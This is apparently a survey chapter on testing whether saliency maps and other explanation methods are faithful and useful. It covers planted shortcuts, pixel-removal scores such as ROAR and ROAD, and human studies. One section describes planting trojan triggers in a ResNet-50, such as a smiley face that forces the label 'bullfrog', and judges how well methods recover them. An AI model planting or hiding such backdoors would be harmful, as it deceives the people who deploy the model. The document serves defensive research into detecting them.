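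Kim and colleagues were testing their own method, and the comparison favoured it because TCAV received the two concepts as inputs and returned a number for each, while people had to estimate importance from a handful of pictures. The experiment also didn't test whether people interpret TCAV scores correctly. And a network that recognizes cabs without captions may still use captions when they are present. Even so, 52% is a poor result, because participants knew they had to compare the photograph with the caption and could see where the caption was.

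### Pasted objects and planted backgrounds

Comparing two networks avoids having to know exactly how much a feature matters to either one. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted 10 kinds of object into 10 kinds of scene, with every combination equally common. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, which is chance, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. An explanation should therefore give the objects more importance in the object network than in the scene network.

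TCAV, whose development Kim also led, showed the largest difference between the networks, closely followed by Grad-CAM. In another test, the researchers trained several scene classifiers, varying how useful a dog in the image was as a clue to the scene. Guided backpropagation traced the dog's edges for every classifier.

In the scene network, a pasted object should get less importance than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this requirement most often. But the gradient had separated the two networks poorly, so the ranking of methods depends on the measure.

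Yang and Kim also optimized a dog-shaped patch that left a network's logits almost unchanged. Apart from those two methods, most still highlighted the dog in over 80% of images. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it looks, because Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions. If half of the dog raises a logit by 3 and the other half lowers it by 3, the dog has no overall effect, but a correct map would still give the first half positive scores.

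Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, treated a planted signal as one of several bugs an engineer might want to find. They put every bird in their training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified the backgrounds alone with 97% accuracy. The researchers compared maps from 15 saliency methods with a map that put all importance on the background. On the SSIM measure of visual similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

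All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second version of the right answer, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps do reveal the planted background. But this version weighted the background by the method's own map of that background without the animal, so it partly compared each method with itself. One SmoothGrad variant rose from 0.075 on the first version to 0.98 on the second, the highest score.

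Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also dispute what the right answer is. They found that a network trained on these images could classify the animals alone, the backgrounds alone and the two together with high accuracy. Like the gull network, it didn't need the background, so a map that marked the animal might have been correct. A map that marked only the background would still leave a dog-shaped hole, and the network might be using that outline.

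Saliency maps were little help with the other bugs. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the maps for a mislabelled image looked much the same as those from a network trained with the right label, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. Maps for clothing pictures also looked similar whether the network had learned to recognize clothing or something else, although their rankings of the pixels were mostly unrelated.

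Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and saliency maps, and answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the networks.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
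|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Some training labels wrong | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for planted backgrounds did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the network. They rejected the networks with other bugs more firmly, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. Most people can recognize some dog breeds without help, so participants might have relied more on the maps in an unfamiliar task.

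### Making the planted signal indispensable

Zhou and colleagues removed the ambiguity by making the original photographs useless for predicting the labels. They took photographs of two similar bird species and flipped each label with a probability of one half. They then altered only the photographs with one of the two labels, by adding a watermark, blurring the edges, dimming the centre, or shifting the colours or adding noise in a stripe. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, so one that exceeds 95% must be using it.

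Of 100 networks, 70 passed that threshold. For these, the researchers measured the share of a map's total attribution that fell in the region $F$ where the alteration could appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The share should be close to 100%, because nothing outside the region helps to predict the label. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A map of random scores would get 40%.

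The region could score poorly on this measure and still stand out to a viewer, because at those averages a pixel inside it gets about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside. But SHAP's success varied greatly with the kind of alteration, and it found large watermarks, which people need the least help spotting, more easily than small ones. The methods also tended to do better when the clue was a watermark's presence rather than its absence. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train a network to use a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it before applying the method to the real network.

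They ran a similar test on attention weights, using a network that classified beer reviews. The only clue to a review's label was whether all its articles were "the" or "a". The network was over 97% accurate, but the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of its attention. This network mixes information between words before it computes attention, so its representations of other words may have contained the clue. The weights would still mislead anyone who read them as a list of the words that mattered.

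Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested reasons more complicated than a single watermark. They used small black images that could contain a letter, a large box and a small box. Under the simplest rule, the answer was 1 if the large box was present. Another rule required both boxes, and in others, one object decided which of the remaining two determined the answer. The networks had to classify new images of every combination of objects almost perfectly, which confirmed that they had learned the rule.

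The researchers counted a map as correct if the overlap between the area it marked and the area it should have marked was more than half of their combined area. Most of the 10 methods did reasonably well on average for simple rules, though all had failures. None met the standard for any of the complex rules, and the methods produced similar maps for networks that followed different rules. Tests with natural backgrounds gave similar but generally worse results.

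Some of the benchmark's expected maps are debatable. Under one rule, an image with the small box but not the large one gets the answer 0, and the expected map marks the small box. The absence of the large box is just as much a reason for the answer, but a map cannot mark it because there are no pixels to mark.

### When the user does not know what to look for

An engineer checking a real network usually does not know whether it has learned a shortcut, let alone which one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with hand X-rays labelled by age group, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of 10 dog breeds. They added either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty.

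They measured reliance by adding the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted class. It counted as sound if, for every signal and class, fewer than 10% switched. A high switch rate shows directly that the signal can override the rest of the image, but not that the network ignores everything else.

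The study tested whether saliency maps match the planted signal when it is present, whether they give a warning when it is absent, and whether they raise false alarms about sound networks. The table shows the similarity (SSIM) between the maps and the hospital tag, for networks that relied on the tag and for sound networks shown the same kind of tagged images.

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
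|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, sound | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, sound | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, sound | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can reveal a visible signal to someone who already suspects it. But the sound networks' maps matched the tag nearly as well as those of the networks that used it, and their gradient maps for dogs matched it better. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not tell from the map whether the network used it.

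The blurred background was much harder to detect. For networks that relied on it, the maps' match with the blurred region was only 0.13 to 0.35 across all methods and datasets. These figures are uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. One would expect a low match, since blur is a property of a whole area and may leave no particular pixels for a map to mark.

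To test whether saliency maps could alert an engineer who has no images with the signal, the researchers compared maps of clean images from planted and sound networks. If the maps were very similar, the engineer would have no reason to suspect the planted network. For hands and the hospital tag, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation but 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. The researchers still conclude that the maps would not have alerted the engineer. The lower figures are ambiguous, because maps from two sound networks with different starting weights would also differ, and a difference is useful only if an engineer can recognize it as a sign of trouble.

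When researchers tested for each planted signal, TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised no false alarms about sound networks. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the scores did not differ significantly between networks with planted signals and sound ones. ACE finds concepts automatically instead of relying on researchers to choose them, but its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

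The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When a test image contained a planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the network relied on the signal than if it did not. The engineer would again have to pick the right test image and notice what the top-ranked training images had in common.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed networks on the same 1-to-5 scale. They warned only some of the participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

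| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Planted, no warning | Planted, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the planted network. Without a warning, the explanations still lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and an engineer who is neutral about a faulty network may well deploy it.

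### A classifier in place of the user

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain far more information about unknown signals than these results suggest. They criticize the use of SSIM, which gave almost the same score to perfect maps (1.00) and random noise (0.965) in one of their tests with artificial maps. SSIM scores can be too high partly because the measure counts areas where both pictures are black as perfect matches, and the correct map for a small signal is mostly black.

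Their alternative replaces the user with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The classifier then learned to tell from an explanation whether the network relied on the signal. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from 60 networks it had not seen, so 50% means it found no useful information in them.

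On one dataset, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate with integrated gradients maps, 80% to 89% with influential training images and 71% to 74% with concepts extracted from the network. On the other dataset, it was at least 98% accurate with the maps and did worse with the other two. The classifier succeeded with those maps even for images that contained no signal and belonged to an unaffected class, where Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing that would help a person.

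The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. Adebayo and colleagues tested what a person could notice in the explanations of one network. Cardozo and colleagues measured how much information a program could extract from the explanations after being trained on 140 networks labeled as faulty or not. The signal was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it. An engineer with 70 examples of networks that had learned the same shortcut would already know what to look for.

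The classifier may also have detected something other than reliance on the signal. Training on altered images could leave small traces throughout a network, which would explain why the classifier succeeded on images without the signal. A fairer test of unknown signals would be to train the classifier on networks whose training images contained squares, then test it on networks whose training images contained stripes. If that worked, a program could screen explanations for faults that people miss.

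### Triggers that are missing from the data

Saliency maps can reveal a shortcut only if the engineer has an image that contains it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared saliency maps with methods that generate images from scratch. The researchers planted 12 "trojans" in a ResNet-50 network, each of which made the network give a wrong label when a particular trigger appeared. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face that turned any image into a "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain. The other four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork, which the network learned to associate with "cicada".

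Casper and colleagues first tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained the pasted triggers, an advantage that an engineer would not have. They measured how well each map correlated with the trigger's location. Most methods did little better than a simple edge detector, if at all.

They then tested seven methods that search for an image or patch that produces the wrong label, and asked people to identify the trigger from the results. Four of the seven were forms of feature visualization. The most successful method adjusted the internal settings of an image generator until its patches fooled the network. These methods needed no images with the trigger and still did better than the saliency methods, although Casper and colleagues see much room for improvement. The saliency methods were scored by correlation and the others by people's answers, so the results don't rank them precisely.

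Activation atlases, like saliency maps, miss any trigger that is absent from the photographs used to make them. To find such a trigger, an engineer would need to generate candidate triggers or collect different photographs.

### How planted signals differ from natural ones

Planted signals are usually stronger and tidier than the shortcuts that networks learn by accident. A hospital tag on every X-ray of one class is a perfect clue in a fixed form, whereas natural clues are often partial and mixed with real evidence. In Casper and colleagues' experiments, pasted pictures triggered the intended label in 92% to 98% of cases, but natural objects did so in only 31% to 43%. The researchers consider the natural-object triggers perhaps the most realistic, since networks trained on ImageNet learn to associate forks with food in much the same way.

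Natural shortcuts may also have no clear location. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, which could affect the whole image. For such a shortcut, the poor results for blur are probably a better guide than the results for the tag.

Failures on planted signals should carry over to real networks more readily than successes. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, while passing does not guarantee success on them. This argument holds when a method fails to mark a large, decisive watermark, but it is less convincing when the test is strict in other ways, such as requiring nearly all of a map's attribution to fall inside one region. *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses an entirely synthetic environment, accepts that its settings may look primitive beside real data and defends them as a laboratory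 for testing methods before deployment.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) argues that planted signals should look natural, and that showing people only images with the bug creates unrealistic expectations. If a shortcut affects 1 image in 100, an engineer who examines 20 maps at random has an 18% chance of seeing one that is affected. Zhou and colleagues suggest using image generators to plant more realistic features.

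The design also works for newer methods, such as sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues tested these on artificial activations with known directions, since nobody knows the true directions in a language model's own activations.

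## Tests that remove the pixels a map marks

Researchers can plant a signal only in a network they train themselves. To test a saliency map of an ordinary network, they usually remove the pixels the map ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. This is the most widely used test of faithfulness because researchers don't have to know in advance what the network relies on.

### Deletion and insertion curves

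*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes an early version of this test. The test replaced 9 × 9 pixel squares with random colours, starting with the square the map ranked highest, and compared the fall in the classifier's score with the fall when the squares were replaced in random order.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores that many later papers report, deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces pixels with a constant colour, starting with those the map ranks highest, and plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better. An analyst could plot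 the logit instead of the probability, because the logit doesn't depend on the scores of other classes.

Suppose a photograph of a gull is divided into four equal patches. One map ranks them head, body, water, sky, and another ranks them sky, water, head, body. The table gives the probability of "gull" as the patches are removed.

| Map | 0% removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
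| Head first | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Sky first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Each strip of the area is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the probabilities at its two ends, so the first map's first strip has an area of 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.15. The first map has the better deletion score. If restoring its patches gave probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, its insertion score would be 0.75.

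The replacement colour can itself add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion because an oval region restored to a plain canvas may look like a balloon. Blur works badly for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

The two scores also favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. The paper recommends deletion because it starts from the real image, though the paper's own method also does best on that score. According to *Look at the Variance!* (2021), the first few pixels changed largely determine both scores.

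### Images with holes

Removing pixels may lower the score of a network trained on intact photographs because the altered image is unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels didn't matter. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the fall came from unfamiliarity rather than lost information.

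They also made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which helped to predict the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. When they removed the top-ranked features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking looked informative. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

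### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks on the altered images. Lower accuracy in the new networks indicates a better map. They trained five networks for each setting, on ImageNet, photographs of food (Food-101) and photographs of birds (Birdsnap). The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

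| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad, gradient | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The three basic methods did worse than random ranking, and averaging them with SmoothGrad didn't help. When the pixels ranked highest by the SmoothGrad version of the gradient were removed, a retrained network still classified 83.1% of the food photographs correctly, compared with 84.5% for intact photographs. The two successful methods also use noisy copies of each image, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in one copy and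 −3 in another, SmoothGrad gives it a score of 0, while the other two give it 9.

Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods did worse than random ranking at every fraction of pixels removed, but their full results show guided backpropagation doing slightly better than random on all three datasets when 10% of pixels were removed. They also ranked pixels by signed scores, which puts a pixel with a large negative gradient among the least important. When they squared the scores first, the basic methods did slightly better than random.

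A more basic objection is that the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Suppose a network identifies gulls only by the water, and a map correctly marks the water. Once the water is removed, a new network can learn to recognize the bird instead, so its accuracy stays high and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant pixels can hide a good ranking this way, which is partly why they test removing several different shares of the pixels. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation was used to select the pixels to remove, retrained networks kept their original accuracy on small photographs until 70% of the pixels were gone.

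Hooker and colleagues consider a fall in accuracy more informative, because it means the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. But cutting whole birds out of bird photographs would make almost any new network less accurate, whichever pixels the original relied on.

### Repairing the test

Retraining also lets a network learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels that a good map marks leaves a hole where the object was, and the new network can answer from the hole's position. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on only the positions of the removed pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's maps, compared with 85% for a network that saw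 the full images.

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes hard to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

If the four direct neighbours have the value 0.6 and the four diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves for all of them together.

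Rong and colleagues compared eight variants of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of methods with the most important pixels removed first had no correlation with the ranking with the least important removed first. With the new filling, the correlation was about 0.6. Retraining then made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD skips it and takes about 1% as long as a test that retrains. The new filling also moved integrated gradients with SmoothGrad from worst to best among the four versions of integrated gradients when the most important pixels were removed first.

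The shape of the removed regions still affects ROAD's results. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird photograph without using any information about a network. A retrained network was 71% accurate when they removed random single pixels, but 28% accurate when they removed one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing scattered pixels leaves most of it in place.

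Blurring a map joins its scattered marks into blobs. Two simple kinds of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78. Song and colleagues prove that such processing can't add information about the network, and can improve the score even when it destroys all the information the map held about the network. The random rectangles are clearer evidence of bias, because blurring might still make a noisy ranking more accurate, as averaging repeated measurements does. In the original ROAR study, removing the pixels marked by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, which may explain part of these methods' lead.

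In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) prepared the network for missing pixels once, without using any map, by training it a little further on images with random parts hidden. They then removed random portions of the area a map marked, never more than the network had been trained to handle. To check the test, they added increasing amounts of noise to a map, so that noisier versions should score worse. With Grad-CAM maps on CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between noise and score should have been −1. It was 0.81 for ordinary removal and 0.99 for ROAR, which both tended to give noisier maps better scores, and −0.60 for the new test. On another dataset, the new test ordered the maps perfectly. The test can therefore detect added noise, but this is easier than ranking two different saliency methods. The network it tests also still differs somewhat from the original.

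Developers can avoid that last problem by training the network they intend to use on partly hidden inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this with the language model RoBERTa, hiding random words while training it for each task. Performance didn't fall on any of 16 datasets.

### Scores that disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, asked whether removal scores are reliable enough to compare saliency methods. They tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on one small CIFAR-10 network, removing up to 100 individual pixels from each of 10,000 images. When they removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input scored best if they replaced the pixels with the average colour, but SHAP scored best if they used random colours.

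Removing the least important pixels first reversed the ranking, putting the edge detector among the best methods and gradient times input last. An edge detector gives low scores to flat areas, and painting a flat area with the average colour removes little that helps identify the object. Methods with negative scores were at a disadvantage because the test removed their most negative pixels first, and those pixels may still matter.

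The ranking of methods also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the ranking is the same for every image and 0 means chance agreement, the highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to whether it will give the better map for the next image. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one network can show only that such scores may be unreliable, not that they always are.

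Removal scores can also conflict with randomization tests, as Binder and colleagues found for guided backpropagation.

### Has any method won?

No saliency method consistently performs best on current networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks under the same conditions, and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM and a variant of it scored highest at locating objects on most networks, but did poorly on transformers with a simplified form of attention. Stricter tests against exact object outlines showed that much of these two methods' lead came from a lenient measure.

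*HiLRP* (2026) tested 14 existing methods on ten networks, and every method failed on at least one network family. The paper also examined faithfulness correlation, a popular score computed by hiding random groups of pixels and correlating the change in output with the sum of their attributions. The methods' average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, well within the variation between images, so the score could not separate good methods from bad ones. Nishankar and colleagues also found that it barely distinguished between methods.

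Papers that introduce a method usually report that it scores best. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes the 196 patches of an image from a vision transformer one at a time. On ImageNet its method, BiCAM, has the best combined score, 0.382 against 0.369 for the runner-up, AGCAM. But AGCAM does slightly better when the most important patches are removed first. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight methods on models that answer questions about pictures. Its own method ranks first, but on the same set of questions a version of LRP for transformers ranks second by one insertion score and fifth by another.

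For language models, these tests remove words or sentences instead of pixels. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes sentences from the prompt and tracks the probability of the model's answer. Adding its graphs to five existing methods improved the results in all 40 comparisons on two datasets. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that its method ranked second or third on deletion and did slightly worse on insertion. The paper attributes this to maps that spread importance over many words, because a little noise can then change the order in which the words are ranked.

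Removal can still produce inputs unfamiliar to the model. *ICE* (2026) finds that scores for language models depend on how words are removed. Deleting them leaves unnatural text, while replacing them may preserve some of the original clue. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) reports results only for removing the first 10% to 30% of an image, before large holes dominate the model's response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that a language model may write much the same answer from memory after the relevant sentence is removed, even if it used that sentence when it was there.

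### What removal measures

Even with a perfect replacement for every missing pixel, these tests would measure the effect of removal, which is only one meaning of importance. For the function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at the input (2, 1), the deletion curve is 1, 1, 0 whichever input is removed first, with an area of 0.75. The test therefore can't show whether the first input deserves more credit than the second, as integrated gradients assigns, or equal credit, as SHAP assigns.

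A large response to removal can also be misleading. *DECAF* (You, 2026) paired photographs with copies that had different backgrounds, gradually uncovered both, and tracked the difference in the network's output. Changing only the method of uncovering raised the total response by nearly 80%, but the part that agreed with the difference between the complete images barely changed. Much of the extra response came from pairs whose complete images produced almost the same output.

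The standard scores also track one class at a time. Deleting the whole dog might lower the probability of "husky" just as fast as deleting only the features that distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu. Elisha and colleagues therefore propose a separate test for maps that explain why a network chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu". It removes the marked pixels and tracks the probability of "shih-tzu" minus that of "husky", which should rise.

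Removing pixels may be the wrong way to test a map used to study small changes, such as whether a slightly larger spot on a retina would change the network's grade. A map could be right about such changes and still do badly on a deletion test.

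## Studies of people using the explanations, in the laboratory and in medicine

A saliency map can do well on a deletion test and still be useless to the person looking at it. Some researchers therefore give people a task, with and without explanations, and count the correct answers. This is a better measure than asking people what they think of an explanation, because they may like a map that doesn't improve their answers.

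### Judging whether the network is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to decide whether a network had labelled pictures correctly. Each person judged 30 pictures, either from ImageNet's full range of classes or from its dog breeds. All participants saw the network's label and confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, an extremal perturbation map, or the three most similar training pictures with the same label. Another group saw a map from a program that marks the most prominent object in a picture without using the network.

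The network's label was wrong for two thirds of the pictures in the study, so someone who always answered "wrong" would score about 67%.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

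On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made almost no difference, and the training pictures helped more. On dog breeds, no explanation helped, and every group did worse than someone would have done by rejecting every label. The training pictures often showed a breed that a layperson could barely tell from the right one.

These pictures were unusually hard, and a third of them were adversarial. The maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. A rule that accepted the network's label whenever its confidence was high enough was right 81% of the time. People who saw the label and confidence reached 85%, and people who also saw a map reached 87% to 89%. The map of the prominent object also raised accuracy into this range, so at least part of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object rather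 than from revealing the network's reasons.

The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning experts. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, compared with 77% for the six who used training pictures. The groups are too small to show which explanation works better for experts, but the result is no evidence that expertise makes the maps more useful.

Participants in that study could use what they already knew about the classes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) made this harder by hiding the class names. It included 19 studies of four kinds of explanation, with 50 online workers in each study.

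In one task, participants saw a photograph and the explanation for a single prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps from a network that identifies bird species, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions had been correct, their judgments would have been right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On ImageNet, they accepted 71% of the correct predictions and 55% of the wrong ones.

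Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when the predictions are wrong. No group judged predictions without an explanation, so the result could also reflect a general tendency to say yes. Such a group would have had no basis for judging, because the class names were hidden.

In another task, participants saw maps for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM on bird photographs, they were right 71% of the time when the network was right and 26% when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 51% and 30%. The low scores for wrong predictions are partly due to the task, because a map that accurately shows why a network misidentified a bird may contain no clue to the right species.

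Asking participants which class the network chose is a fairer test. They answered correctly for 69% of the bird photographs that the network classified correctly and 54% of those it got wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 48% and 36%. The maps conveyed something about the network, but people often couldn't tell from them which class it had chosen.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, or 11 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as driving. A survey of preferences alone would have made the explanations look more useful than they were.

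Scores for how well a map locates the object also poorly predicted how useful the map was to people. Nguyen and colleagues found that the correlation between three such scores and people's accuracy never exceeded 0.22. Kim, Meister and colleagues found almost no correlation between the scores and participants' confidence in a prediction.

### Predicting the network's answers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether 1,150 online workers could predict a network's answers to new pictures after studying explanations of it. In each of three training rounds, participants saw five pictures with the network's answers, and most also saw saliency maps. After each round, everyone predicted the network's answers to seven new pictures without maps. The network had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

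The researchers used three networks. One told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another told two families of plants apart by their leaves, which is hard for non-botanists. The third was an ordinary ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half of the husky, wolf and fox pictures were ones the network had misclassified, so participants who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would predict its answers badly. As a control, one group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the network.

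The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

| Map shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Eye-catching parts (control) | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
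| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |

For the husky network, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave statistically significant improvements. Grad-CAM's gain of 20 percentage points is among the strongest evidence that saliency maps can help people understand a network. The control maps produced no such gain, so the benefit came from information about the network. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave significant improvements for leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

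People did much better in the husky experiment than in the one with captions that name the class, where they scored 52% and had only a few maps to judge from. Colin and colleagues gave participants 15 examples with the network's answers and tested them on new pictures, so they could work out a rule and apply it.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for, as with the woodpecker's head. The researchers measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful where the regions were more alike, but with only three datasets, this pattern could have other causes. People also needed to know what favours "kit fox" over "red fox", and Elisha and colleagues note that most maps don't address this kind of question.

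Deletion scores did not predict which maps would help people. For huskies and leaves, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. A better deletion score is therefore no evidence that a map will help its users. Deletion may still be a good measure of faithfulness, since a faithful map may be too complicated to learn from.

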